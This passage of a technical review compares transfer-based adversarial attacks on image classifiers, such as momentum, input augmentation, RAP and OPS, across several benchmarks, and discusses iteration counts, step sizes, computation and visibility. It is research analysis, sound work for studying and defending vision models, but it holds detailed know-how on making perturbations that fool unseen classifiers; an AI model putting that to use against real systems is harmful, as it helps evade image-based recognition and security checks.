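where $r$ is random noise. This joins input augmentation to the sampling of neighbours that VT uses. OPS has the highest success rate of any augmentation method in the benchmark on every target, including 90.6% on the vision transformer, where L2T is next with 63.2%. However, the benchmark fixes the number of iterations and not the number of copies, so some of the difference between methods may come from extra computation.

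### Smoother gradients

Yun and colleagues give a mathematical reason why averaging over transformed copies might help. Their simplest case is the Gaussian averaging that Wu and colleagues used, with a standard deviation of 1. If $f(x) = \nabla J(x, y)$ is the surrogate's gradient, the average is

$$\hat f(x) = \int f(t)\, \varphi(x - t)\, dt$$

where φ is the bell curve of the noise. They prove that $\hat f$ cannot change by more than

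$$I \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\, I$$

per unit of distance, where $I$ is the most that the loss itself can change per unit of distance.

The proof works because $x$ appears only inside the bell curve, so moving the image a little changes the weights on the values $f(t)$ but not the values themselves. The bell curve is smooth, so the weights change gradually, however jagged $f$ is. Along any one direction, the bound is $I$ times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. More noise lowers the bound, and the argument extends to other noise whose density has no sudden jumps.

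A smoother gradient changes direction less between iterations, which should help transfer for the same reason as Wu and colleagues' averaging. However, the theorem only bounds how fast the surrogate's gradient changes and does not show that it gets closer to the target's. The theorem also covers only added random noise, which is different from resizing an image or turning it grey. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that all their operations meet its conditions.

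They therefore measured smoothness directly, as the cosine similarity between successive gradients during attacks on Inception-v3. Attacks with more similar gradients tended to transfer better to the other ImageNet networks. The theory predicts this, but the attacks also used different numbers of copies, from one to 165. Averaging over more copies reduces sampling noise, which would make successive gradients more similar whether or not smoothness causes transfer.

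Adding Gaussian noise to the chain of DI, SI and TI, with 165 copies, gave the most similar gradients, but it transferred slightly less well than a mixture of six augmentation methods with only 30 copies. If gradient smoothness were all that mattered, the chain with noise should have transferred much better. Yun and colleagues conclude that other factors may play a part, but do not identify them.

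### How different the copies are

Input augmentation may help an attack transfer because the augmented copies of an image differ from one another. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure this variety by how much each augmentation changes the logit of the surrogate's top prediction, over 5,000 images and ten random runs. They then compared it with how well each method transferred when every method used five copies.

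| Method | Average change in the top logit |
|---|---|
| DI | 0.23 |
| TI | 0.0017 |
| SI | 0.00039 |
| VT | 0.000091 |
| Admix | −0.035 |

DI changed the logit most and transferred best, while Admix changed it least and transferred worst. Zhao and colleagues think the size of the change explains both results.

The measure does not really support that. Admix has the lowest value only because its value is negative. In absolute terms, 0.035 is about 20 times TI's value and 90 times SI's, which would make Admix the second most diverse method. The negative value also implies that the measure averages signed changes, so an augmentation that raised half the logits by 2 and lowered the other half by 2 would score zero. Even the signed values do not match the order of attack success in the middle of the table. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, VT fooled more images than SI on all four standard targets,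 despite its smaller value.

A bigger problem is that the attack uses the gradient, not the logit, and two copies with identical logits can have very different gradients. Comparing the directions of the copies' gradients would be more relevant. DI's value is 135 times TI's, yet they fooled DenseNet121 at nearly the same rate, 99.0% and 96.9%.

### Keeping the label

Variety has a limit, because the network still has to recognise the object. A transformation is label-preserving if the transformed image still belongs to its original class and a good classifier still says so. Lin and colleagues ask for more than this. Their loss-preserving transformation satisfies

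$$J(T(x), y) \approx J(x, y)$$

for every image. If dimming a photograph lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6, the label survives but the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the dimming preserves the label and not the loss.

Augmented copies that are too distorted for the surrogate to recognise do disproportionate damage to the attack. Gradients grow as the surrogate's confidence in the true class falls, so early in the attack one such copy can outweigh dozens that the surrogate still recognises. Its gradient points towards making an unrecognisable picture look even less like the true class, which may have little to do with the original photograph. Momentum's normalisation doesn't correct this, because the attacker applies it after averaging the copies' gradients.

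Yun and colleagues tested two ways to combine the same operations. In parallel composition, each operation works on its own copy of the image. In serial composition, each operation works on the output of the previous one, so the distortions accumulate. They also measured how many transformed clean images the surrogate, Inception-v3, still classified correctly.

| Composition | Surrogate's accuracy on transformed clean images | Average transfer success |
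|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 82.4% | 88.9% |
| Serial | 21.0% | 26.1% |

Transfer and recognition collapsed together, which is good evidence that keeping the label matters. But nearly a fifth of the clean images also lost their label under parallel composition, and that attack transferred very well, so not every copy needs to keep its label.

Mixing in another image risks changing the label because it adds evidence for a second class. The harm depends on how the two images are combined. CutMix pastes a piece of another photograph over up to half of the original. Adding it to the chain of DI, SI and TI lowered average transfer from 81.8% to 54.0%, while adding CutOut, which blanks out up to 40% of the image, raised it to 84.1%. The areas differ slightly, but the contrast suggests that a missing part disrupts a network less than a competing object does.

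Mixup hurts the attack for a related reason. It gives neither image priority, so the second can dominate the blend, and it mixes the labels too, which brings in gradients for the wrong class. In the *Admix* paper, mixup lowered success on the surrogate itself from 100% to 71.8%, while Admix kept it at 100%. Admix avoids both problems by keeping the whole original image, adding the other at a fifth of its strength, and keeping the original label.

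Zhao and colleagues judge Admix unsuitable as a label-preserving augmentation because it lowers the top logit. The average drop of 0.035 is too small to change many predictions, but it could hide a minority of images for which the surrogate predicts the added object instead. One could measure that minority by mixing clean images with Admix and counting how many the surrogate classifies correctly, as Yun and colleagues did for their compositions.

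## What happens to transfer success as iterations increase?

Most papers run untargeted attacks for ten iterations. This choice affects any comparison between methods, because some have reached their best transfer success by then and others are still improving. The number of iterations is also hard to interpret without the step size, since under a budget of 16 levels, ten steps of 1.6 levels and ten steps of 5 levels are very different attacks.

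### Smaller steps or a longer run

An attacker can add iterations by dividing the same total distance into smaller steps or by taking more steps of the same size. Dong and colleagues divide a total distance ε into T steps of size α = ε/T, so doubling T halves the step size.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that raising a certain pixel's value would help fool the target, and that the surrogate's gradient points up in 70% of iterations, independently each time. An attack without momentum then raises the pixel by 0.4α per step on average. With a budget of 16 levels, the pixel ends up as follows, where "size" is the root mean square change in either direction.

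| Iterations | α = ε/T: average rise | α = ε/T: size | α = 1.6: average rise | α = 1.6: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 16 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |

With α = ε/T, the pixel's average rise is the same for any number of iterations. More iterations only average out the random part of its movement, so the perturbation gets smaller. With a fixed step, the pixel drifts up until clipping stops it and then stays close to the limit. The model is incomplete, because real gradients are not independent from one iteration to the next and smaller steps follow a curved loss surface more closely. But it does show that more iterations can produce a smaller perturbation or a much larger one, depending on how the step size is set.

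Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM transfers worse after ten iterations than after one. Under their rule for α, however, the longer attack probably also changed the image less, so the finding does not show that running the same attack for more iterations makes it transfer worse.

Two other studies used much longer runs with a fixed step. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) ran more than 30 methods for 100 iterations each. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues), which introduced the RAP attack, ran every attack for 400. Such settings can be compared by Tα/ε, the total distance a pixel could travel as a multiple of the budget.

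| Study | Budget (levels) | Step (levels) | Iterations | Tα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, untargeted | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Wu and colleagues | 15 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | 1 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, targeted | 16 | 1.6 | 300 | 30 |
| Qin and colleagues | 16 | 2 | 400 | 50 |

A pixel must move twice the budget to go from one limit to the other. In the top three settings, a pixel that has moved all the way in the wrong direction cannot reach the opposite limit, but in the bottom three it can cross the full range many times.

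### Momentum methods stop improving early

Zhao and colleagues plotted the most detailed curves of transfer success against iterations, covering three gradient stabilisation methods (MI, NI and PI) and five input augmentation methods (DI, TI, SI, VT and Admix). They used Inception-v3, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG-19, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and 5,000 images that all four networks classify correctly. Each attack used only its own core technique, so the augmentation attacks had no momentum, and all of them averaged gradients over five input copies.

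The transfer success of the gradient stabilisation attacks MI, NI and PI levelled off within ten iterations. Running them for longer did not reliably help and sometimes lowered their success. Zhao and colleagues call this overfitting and say earlier work missed it because it used only a few iterations. The input augmentation attacks, by contrast, had not converged after so few iterations. For their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues therefore ran gradient stabilisation for 10 iterations and input augmentation for 50.

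Both sets of curves showed the same patterns on three other surrogates. The 2025 revision of the paper also shows gradient stabilisation becoming less successful with more iterations on two harder targets, a vision transformer and PubDef, which was trained to resist images transferred from 24 public models. The decline is therefore not limited to convolutional or undefended targets.

Randomness in the attacks is not the cause either. MI, NI and PI are deterministic and gave identical results when Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images. The augmentation attacks use random transformations, but the standard deviation of their success rates was at most 1.3 percentage points.

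A bigger gap is the step size. Zhao and colleagues list the decay factor, noise range and other settings for each attack, but not α. Without it, there is no way to tell how much of the early levelling-off is simple arithmetic. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after ε/α iterations. If only a fraction $p$ of its steps go in that direction, the number is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\epsilon}{\alpha\,(2p-1)}$$

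With steps of 1.6 levels, this gives 25 iterations for $p = 0.7$ and 100 for $p = 0.55$. Momentum makes the steps more consistent, so pixels should reach their limits sooner.

The difference between the two families may therefore come partly from momentum rather than augmentation. An augmentation attack with momentum might also level off early. Zhao and colleagues combined methods from the two families, adding MI to the augmentation attacks and DI to the gradient stabilisation attacks. The ranking within each family stayed largely the same, but this does not show at which iteration each combination stopped improving.

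Wang and colleagues run every untargeted attack in their 2026 benchmark for ten iterations, so their results can neither confirm nor contradict these curves. But they add momentum to the augmentation methods by default, which probably reduces the disadvantage of running so few iterations. Zhao and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against iterations, which would show whether an attack had stopped too early or run too long.

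### The plain attack catches up slowly

MI has a large lead over I-FGSM after ten iterations, but we can't infer from this how much of it would remain if both ran for longer. Two studies help to answer this, both using ResNet50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and an ImageNet-style set of 1,000 images.

| Setting and target | I-FGSM | MI | MI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 10 steps of 1.6: VGG-16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 21.4 points |
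| Wang and colleagues, 10 steps of 1.6: Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 19.7 points |
| Qin and colleagues, 400 steps of 2: VGG-16 | 78.0% | 82.4% | 4.4 points |
| Qin and colleagues, 400 steps of 2: Inception-v3 | 34.6% | 50.3% | 15.7 points |

The extra iterations may not explain the whole rise from 36.5% to 78.0%, because the VGG-16 in the longer experiment has batch normalisation, and other details of the networks and image processing may differ too. Such differences can have a large effect. With ten iterations of MI from ResNet50, Zhao and colleagues fooled VGG-19 on 78.1% of images, about 20 points more than Wang and colleagues achieved on VGG-16 with the same budget.

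Comparing MI's lead within each study is safer, because both attacks face the same target. MI loses most of its lead on VGG-16 in the longer run but keeps most of it on Inception-v3. So momentum speeds up the attack and, at least on some targets, also makes the final image transfer better. A ten-iteration test cannot separate these two benefits.

The results for DenseNet121 are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues' MI images fooled it 85.7% of the time after ten iterations, and Qin and colleagues' fooled it 85.8% of the time after 400. If the two experiments are comparable, the extra 390 iterations added almost nothing. On Inception-v3, MI's success rate was 55.8% after ten iterations and 50.3% after 400, which looks like the decline that Zhao and colleagues describe. But the plain attack also did worse in Qin and colleagues' experiment (34.6% against 43.6%), so the target or the images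 may have been harder.

The plain attack can transfer poorly even after many iterations. Li and colleagues ran I-FGSM on ResNet50 for 100 iterations with half the usual budget. They counted only images that all ten of their networks had classified correctly, and the targets still classified an average of 87.8% of the altered images correctly. Several targets were vision transformers, and each target resized and cropped the images as it normally would before classifying them. When Li and colleagues left out that processing, accuracy fell only slightly, to 86.2%. Starting from a random point within the budget usually made the attack slightly worse.

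### Looking ahead with more gradients

In Zhao and colleagues' curves, NI and PI both beat MI. NI looks ahead along all the past gradients, while PI uses only the latest one. NI did better than PI at the beginning of the attack, but PI then overtook it.

To find out why, they varied how many previous gradients the attack used to look ahead. With a decay factor of 1, as in their experiments, the look-ahead point can be written as

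$$x'_t + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_{t-k}$$

where each $g$ is the gradient from one earlier iteration. Setting $N$ to 1 gives PI, and setting it to 100 gives NI. Success fell as $N$ increased, and PI did best.

The formula also explains why the two methods start so close together. At the second iteration there is only one earlier gradient, so NI and PI look ahead to the same point. At the tenth iteration NI adds up nine gradients, and at the hundredth it adds up 99.

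Zhao and colleagues conclude that using more past gradients hurts, but increasing $N$ also moves the look-ahead point further away. Suppose the code scales each gradient so that its average absolute value is 1, and α is 1.6 levels. One gradient then moves the look-ahead point an average of 1.6 levels per pixel value. A hundred gradients that all point the same way would move it 160 levels, and a hundred unrelated ones would move it about 16. At 160 levels, the attack computes the gradient on an image that hardly resembles the original photograph, so it is not surprising that the gradient is less useful.

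The experiment therefore cannot show whether old gradients are bad or the look-ahead is too long. Rescaling the sum to the same length for every $N$ would separate the two. If success still fell as $N$ increased, the age of the gradients would be the more likely cause.

The way the code scales the gradients could also explain why Li and colleagues found almost no difference between PI, NI and MI. They measured the average accuracy of the targets over all their choices of surrogate, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Combined with the same four input augmentations, PI reduced accuracy to 42.42%, NI to 42.45% and MI to 42.46%. If their code divides each gradient by its L1 norm, the look-ahead is far too short to matter, and all three methods are practically the same attack. The augmentations may also leave little for the look-ahead to improve, or the difference may disappear at half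 the usual budget.

### Why success levels off or falls

Researchers have proposed or could propose several reasons for the shape of the curves, and few of them have had a direct test.

One possibility is that the pixels run out of room. The image-quality figures that Zhao and colleagues report make it possible to estimate how much of the budget each attack uses. They give the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image distortion, which converts to a root mean square change in levels:

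$$\text{change} \approx \frac{255}{10^{\text{PSNR}/20}}$$

An attack that changed every pixel value by the full 16 levels would have a PSNR of about 24.05. MI's PSNR of 24.85 after ten iterations corresponds to a change of about 14.6 levels, and the figure for NI and PI is about 12.7. The five augmentation attacks change pixel values by between 10 and 11 levels, even after 50 iterations. Gradient stabilisation attacks have therefore used most of their budget by the time their transfer success levels off.

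But a used-up perturbation budget can explain only why transfer success levels off. If every pixel stayed at its limit, the image would stop changing and the success rate would stay the same. For success to fall, pixels have to keep changing, and some of those changes must help the attack on the surrogate but not on the target.

The perturbation budget also does not determine the attack's maximum success rate. Qin and colleagues added RAP, which searches for flat maxima, to the 400-iteration MI attack from ResNet50. With the same budget and number of iterations, success rose from 85.8% to 95.0% on DenseNet121 and from 50.3% to 75.9% on Inception-v3. RAP needs far more computation, but much better adversarial images existed within the perturbation budget, and MI did not find them in 400 iterations.

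Qin and colleagues think that ordinary attacks end at sharp optima that exist only on the surrogate. They moved finished images in a random direction, plotted the surrogate's loss, and found that it was flatter around images made with RAP. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, although RAP could succeed for reasons other than flatness.

Starting RAP's inner search only after 100 ordinary iterations worked slightly better than using it from the beginning, with 96.1% success on DenseNet121 and 77.4% on Inception-v3. So if the first 100 iterations overfit the image to the surrogate, later iterations with a different objective can reverse the overfitting.

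Another possible reason is that momentum responds too slowly to changes in the gradient. With a decay factor of 1, the running total keeps every past gradient at full weight. If a pixel's gradient is +1 for ten iterations and then changes to −0.5, the total takes 20 more iterations to return to zero, and the attack keeps pushing the pixel up in the meantime. With a decay factor of 0.9, the total would change sign after eight.

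This delay may not hurt transfer. The late gradients may suit only the surrogate, in which case the delay would limit their effect on the image. Zhao and colleagues' look-ahead experiment does not settle the question, because it changed only the point at which the attack computed the gradient, and the running total still included every past gradient. Repeating the long runs with smaller decay factors would be a better test.

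The goal of an untargeted attack also changes once the surrogate is fooled. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y$$

At first the surrogate is confident in the true class $y$, so the two largest terms nearly cancel and the attack raises a mixture of the other classes. Once the surrogate gives almost all its probability to one wrong class $c$, the gradient is approximately

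$$\nabla_x J \approx \nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_y$$

The attack is then nearly the same as a targeted attack towards $c$, except that the surrogate determines the class. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MI fools ResNet50 on almost every image within ten iterations, so most later iterations would be of this kind. Since targeted attacks transfer poorly, this could explain why the later iterations achieve so little. The explanation follows from the formula, but the iteration curves do not test it. One test would be to stop the attack from favouring any particular wrong class once the surrogate is fooled, and see whether transfer success keeps rising.

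Input augmentation may avoid some of these problems because it draws new transformations in every iteration. With five copies per iteration, an attack has used 50 random versions of the image after ten iterations and 250 after fifty. A perturbation that depends on the exact position of one edge might raise the loss on a few versions but is unlikely to raise it on all of them, so the new versions keep correcting it as the attack continues.

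Yun and colleagues argue for a different explanation, that augmentation smooths the surrogate's gradients. Smoothing applies from the first iteration, so it can explain why these attacks transfer better, but less easily why they keep improving for longer. To compare the two explanations, one could draw five transformations at the start and reuse them throughout. The gradients would still be averages over five copies, but the attack would get no new views. If success then levelled off early, new views would probably explain the longer improvement.

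### Targeted attacks need a different scale

A targeted attack has to change the logits much more than an untargeted one. Suppose a network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9, a similar breed 0.05 and "teapot" 0.0001. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the similar breed's logit is 2.9 below beagle's, while teapot's is 9.1 below. An untargeted attack only has to close the smaller gap, whereas a targeted attack towards "teapot" has to close the larger one and also raise teapot's logit above those of the other 998 classes.

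Zhao and colleagues argue that the two tasks also differ in kind. An untargeted attack only needs the target model to be sensitive to small changes, whereas a targeted attack has to put features of the chosen class into the image.

For years, researchers ran targeted attacks for about as few iterations as untargeted ones. This changed after Zhao, Liu and Larson published *On Success and Simplicity* in 2021. According to Qin and colleagues, the paper showed that simple iterative attacks could achieve relatively high targeted transfer with many more iterations and a different loss. These simple attacks even beat more complicated ones that target a network's internal features.

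The logit loss is the negative of the chosen class's logit. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the surrogate grows confident in the chosen class, whereas the gradient of the logit loss with respect to that logit stays constant. A single sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so this difference matters most when the attack adds up gradients across iterations without normalising them. The gradients also differ in direction, because cross-entropy also lowers the logits of competing classes, while the logit loss only raises the chosen one.

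Wang and colleagues define I-FGSM with a step size α of ε/T, but they keep the step at 1.6 levels in their 300-iteration targeted attacks. The two rules agree at ten iterations. At 300, the formula would give steps of only 0.053 levels, and a pixel could move no more than 16 levels in total. With fixed steps it can move 480 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range 15 times. Running 300 iterations at the fixed step size therefore gives the attack many chances to reverse early changes, which the smaller steps would not.

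More iterations alone are not enough. Zhao and colleagues tested targeted attacks with the three gradient stabilisation methods. MI and NI always stayed below 3% success, and their success rates fell if they ran for too long, while PI eventually reached 9.4% on average. The researchers suggest that a targeted attack needs a more accurate direction and that PI's look-ahead provides it.

This result also suggests that accumulated momentum does not fully explain overfitting. PI and NI keep the same kind of running total, so if that total alone caused the decline, PI's targeted success should have fallen as NI's did.

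Qin and colleagues' targeted curves show that the stopping point can reverse a comparison. They attacked DenseNet121 and VGG-16 with examples crafted on ResNet50, using MI and Admix with and without RAP. RAP made both attacks slightly less successful in the early iterations, but the versions with RAP then overtook those without it and finished far ahead.

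## Which methods transfer best when compared on equal terms?

DI, the resizing-and-padding attack from 2018, easily beats Admix in one large benchmark and loses to it in another. Both benchmarks use ResNet50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, but they select images differently. Zhao and colleagues count 5,000 images that four convolutional networks, including VGG-19 and Inception-v3, had classified correctly, while Wang and colleagues count all of their 1,000 images, including any that were misclassified before the attack.

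| Benchmark and target | DI | Admix |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: VGG-19 | 99.1% | 83.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues: Inception-v3 | 69.8% | 53.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues: ViT | 36.9% | 26.5% |
| Wang and colleagues: VGG-16 | 71.0% | 79.9% |
| Wang and colleagues: Inception-v3 | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Wang and colleagues: ViT | 27.5% | 32.5% |

### Why DI and Admix change places

The two teams ran the attacks quite differently. The figures for the 2026 benchmark assume that it keeps each method's original number of copies.

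| Setting | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per iteration, DI | 5 | 1 |
| Copies per iteration, Admix | 5 | 15 |
| Iterations | 50 | 10 |
| Momentum | No | Yes |
| Gradients per image, DI | 250 | 10 |
| Gradients per image, Admix | 250 | 150 |

The choice of images probably isn't the reason, because each benchmark tests DI and Admix on the same images. Selecting only images that the targets already classify correctly also excludes those that would count as successes without an attack, so it should have made the 2018 attack's 99.1% harder to reach.

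Momentum and the number of iterations are also unlikely to explain the reversal. When Zhao and colleagues added momentum (MI) to the augmentation attacks, the ranking hardly changed. With five copies each, DI and TI stayed ahead of the other augmentation attacks throughout the run.

That leaves the number of copies, which Zhao and colleagues tested separately, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet50 as the target.

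| Attack | Copies per iteration | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

VT beats single-copy DI by about three points, but falls almost eight points behind when DI also gets 20 copies. Every augmentation attack tested improved with more copies, so when a paper gives its new method 20 copies and the old one a single copy, part of the measured difference comes from the extra copies.

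In the 2026 benchmark, DEM, a variant of DI that averages gradients over several resized versions of the image, beats Admix on all seven undefended targets, with 93.1% on VGG-16 and 48.2% on the vision transformer. DEM also uses different resizing factors from DI, so the extra copies may not account for the whole gain. Still, DEM's results show that DI's low score in that benchmark is weak evidence against resizing in general.

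Zhao and colleagues ran every attack with only its core technique. For Admix, this presumably means mixing in other images without the original method's five brightness scales, which is consistent with Admix doing worse than SI on all four standard targets in their results. In the 2026 benchmark, Admix beats SI on all seven targets, as expected if that version adds mixing to SI's scaled copies.

The benchmarks test different things. One compares resizing with mixing, and the other compares two methods roughly as originally published. Neither compares DI using 15 copies with the complete Admix attack, with the same number of iterations and the same momentum for both.

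### Results on seven undefended targets

The 2026 benchmark covers far more methods, including newer ones. The table below gives its results for ResNet50 images on three targets, followed by the mean over all seven undefended targets (three convolutional networks and four networks that use attention). The gradient counts again assume the original settings. A dash means the count depends on a number of copies that the benchmark paper does not give.

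| Method | Gradients per image | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient stabilisation** | | | | | |
| I-FGSM (baseline) | 10 | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| MI | 10 | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| VT | 210 | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 54.6% |
| Enhanced momentum | 110 | 84.7% | 64.3% | 25.2% | 58.3% |
| PGN | 400 | 88.7% | 85.5% | 50.1% | 75.7% |
| MEF | 200 | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
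| **Input augmentation, with MI** | | | | | |
| TI (kernel) | 10 | 57.9% | 38.9% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| DI | 10 | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| SI | 50 | 70.2% | 52.1% | 24.5% | 48.5% |
| Admix | 150 | 79.9% | 67.7% | 32.5% | 61.1% |
| DEM | – | 93.1% | 91.0% | 48.2% | 76.4% |
| L2T | – | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 85.5% |
| OPS | – | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

The last column gives recalculated means because the "Average" that Wang and colleagues print covers 13 networks, including five defended models and the surrogate itself, ResNet50, on which nearly every attack succeeds. For I-FGSM, ResNet50 alone contributes 7.7 of the 27.7 points in that average.

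The difference can change how the methods rank. By the printed average, TI is slightly better than plain momentum (38.8% against 38.3%), but on the undefended targets it is three points worse. Wang and colleagues name PGN as the second-best gradient method, after MEF. On the undefended targets, PGN and FGSRA, an attack that samples neighbours in the frequency domain, are nearly tied for second at 75.7% and 75.8%.

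Gaps that small mean very little, because with 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% on one target has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing both attacks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.1 points is still effectively a tie, and MEF's 1.2-point lead over L2T is also small.

Wang and colleagues observe that augmentation often outperforms gradient stabilisation. The comparison gives augmentation an advantage, because the augmentation attacks run on top of MI, which is itself a stabilisation method, whereas MEF and PGN use no resizing, shifting or mixing. If OPS is excluded, the best stabilisation method performs about as well as the best augmentation method, despite this disadvantage.

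### What the gains cost

An attack spends most of its time computing gradients, so the number of gradients per image is a reasonable first measure of cost:

$$\text{gradients per image} = \text{iterations} \times \text{gradients per iteration}$$

Ten iterations with one copy take 10 gradient computations, and fifty iterations with five copies take 250. The main results of Zhao and colleagues are therefore fair within each family but unequal between families, since MI gets 10 gradients and DI gets 250. They chose these settings to let every attack converge, but comparing attacks on equal computation is also a kind of equality and can produce a different winner.

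DI performs very well for the amount of computation it needs. In the 2026 benchmark, it raises MI's mean from 34.3% to 50.9% without extra gradients. It also beats SI on all seven targets with a fifth of the gradients. VT has a higher mean than DI but needs 21 times as many gradients, and almost all of its lead comes from the four networks that use attention. On the three convolutional networks, the two methods are within a point of each other.

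The same calculation weakens one of the criticisms Wang and colleagues make in their benchmark. They cite AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, two later attacks that adapt the step size, as signs of unfair comparison in the literature because neither beats VT. But neither averages over sampled neighbours, as the benchmark describes them, so VT uses about 21 times as much computation. Compared with MI, which uses the same amount of computation as they do, AI-FGTM still scores lower (31.5% against 34.3%), but AdaMSI-FGM scores higher, at 37.7%.

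MEF is the strongest of the methods in the table whose gradient counts are known, and extra computation does not explain its lead over the other stabilisation methods there. It beats VT by 32 points while using slightly fewer gradients, and PGN by 11 points while using half as many. The PGN comparison agrees with Qiu and colleagues' claim that their method surpasses the previous best with half the computation.

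The cost of OPS is harder to pin down. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), which builds a new update rule into OPS, gives an algorithm that draws $N_e$ random perturbations and $N_p$ transformations. It computes a gradient for every pairing of the two, plus one for the untransformed image:

$$\text{gradients per image} = T\,(N_e N_p + 1)$$

If the original OPS samples in the same way, ten iterations require 260 gradients with five of each and 1,010 with ten of each. To match MEF's 200 gradients over ten iterations, the product of the two sample counts would have to be 19. An attacker could therefore easily use several times MEF's computation on OPS with settings that don't look excessive.

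The benchmark doesn't test whether OPS would still win with 200 gradients, but it would probably keep some of its lead. Extra copies bring diminishing returns: Yun and colleagues found that 30 copies transferred about as well as 165. PGN uses 400 gradients and is still 18 points behind MEF on the vision transformer, so computation alone is unlikely to explain OPS's 22-point lead over MEF on that target. On VGG-16, though, OPS leads by only 3.5 points, and using fewer copies could plausibly remove that lead.

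L2T has a similar problem because it searches for good transformations. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that such attacks typically need significantly more computation than attacks with a single transformation. L2T nearly ties with MEF, but it could do better or worse than MEF if both used the same amount of computation.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, propose comparing augmentation attacks using the same number of transformed copies, $N$, because otherwise a better result could come from a larger sample rather than a better transformation. They report that their own method, which stretches parts of the image and changes its perspective, outperforms the others under this rule. They also suggest that if the early layers of the surrogate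 respond to two copies in nearly the same way, the gradients may be redundant even if the copies look different to a person.

A standard formula shows how much redundancy could matter. Suppose that each copy's gradient contains an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the average of $m$ copies is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

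With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between copies, five copies reduce the variance to 36% of its original value and twenty reduce it to 24%. With ρ = 0.8, five reduce it to 84% and twenty to 81%, so the extra fifteen make little difference. This might be why 20 noisy copies in VT help less than 20 resized ones in DI, but the copies experiment did not measure the correlations.

Gradient counts also exclude the time needed to warp an image, restyle it with another network, or train any network the attack requires beforehand. Their advantage is that they are the same on every computer.

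### Combining the two families

Combining momentum and augmentation improves transfer by more than the sum of their separate gains. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, DI and MI each added about 21 points to I-FGSM's success on Inception-v4, but together they added 49, still with one gradient per iteration. Of the large improvements in the literature on these two families, this one needs the least computation.

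When two methods each compute several gradients per iteration, combining them multiplies those numbers. VT computes 21 gradients per iteration and SI computes five, so an attack that makes five scaled copies at each of VT's 21 points computes 105 per iteration, or 1,050 over ten iterations. Zhao and colleagues warn that combining attacks increases computation and also makes the changes to the images easier to see.

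A strong combination can also hide the differences between its parts. Li and colleagues report useful combinations of augmentations and optimisers, but in their benchmark MI, NI and PI performed almost identically on top of the same four augmentations. A paper could add a new momentum rule to those augmentations and report a high success rate even if the rule contributed almost nothing. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing a method with others of its own kind before combining it with different kinds. Wang and colleagues also prefer comparisons within a category, with separate tests of how well methods from different categories work together.

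### The same budget can look very different

Two attacks with the same budget of 16/255 can differ in visibility, because the budget limits the change to each pixel while a person looks at the whole image. Zhao and colleagues measured visibility in several ways, including LPIPS, which compares how a neural network's layers respond to the original and altered images. Lower values mean the images look more alike.

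| Attack | LPIPS, budget 16/255 | LPIPS, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.175 | 0.058 |
| MI | 0.290 | 0.104 |
| NI | 0.300 | 0.112 |
| PI | 0.303 | 0.112 |
| DI | 0.176 | 0.062 |
| TI | 0.178 | 0.063 |
| SI | 0.187 | 0.068 |
| Admix | 0.187 | 0.070 |
| VT | 0.200 | 0.074 |

DI is hardly more visible than plain PGD, while the three momentum attacks are much more visible, probably because they use more of the perturbation budget. The augmentation attacks here ran without momentum, and adding it, as the 2026 benchmark does, probably makes them more visible.

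Comparing attacks at similar visibility would therefore favour DI even more. With half the budget, DI still fools VGG-19 on 92.6% of images and DenseNet121 on 91.6%. MI with the full budget fools them on 78.1% and 85.7%, although it alters the images far more visibly (an LPIPS of 0.290 against 0.062). On the harder targets, MI with the full budget does better than DI with half the budget, at 55.8% against 46.4% on Inception-v3 and 31.4% against 20.7% on the vision transformer. DI also used 25 times as many gradients in these tests.

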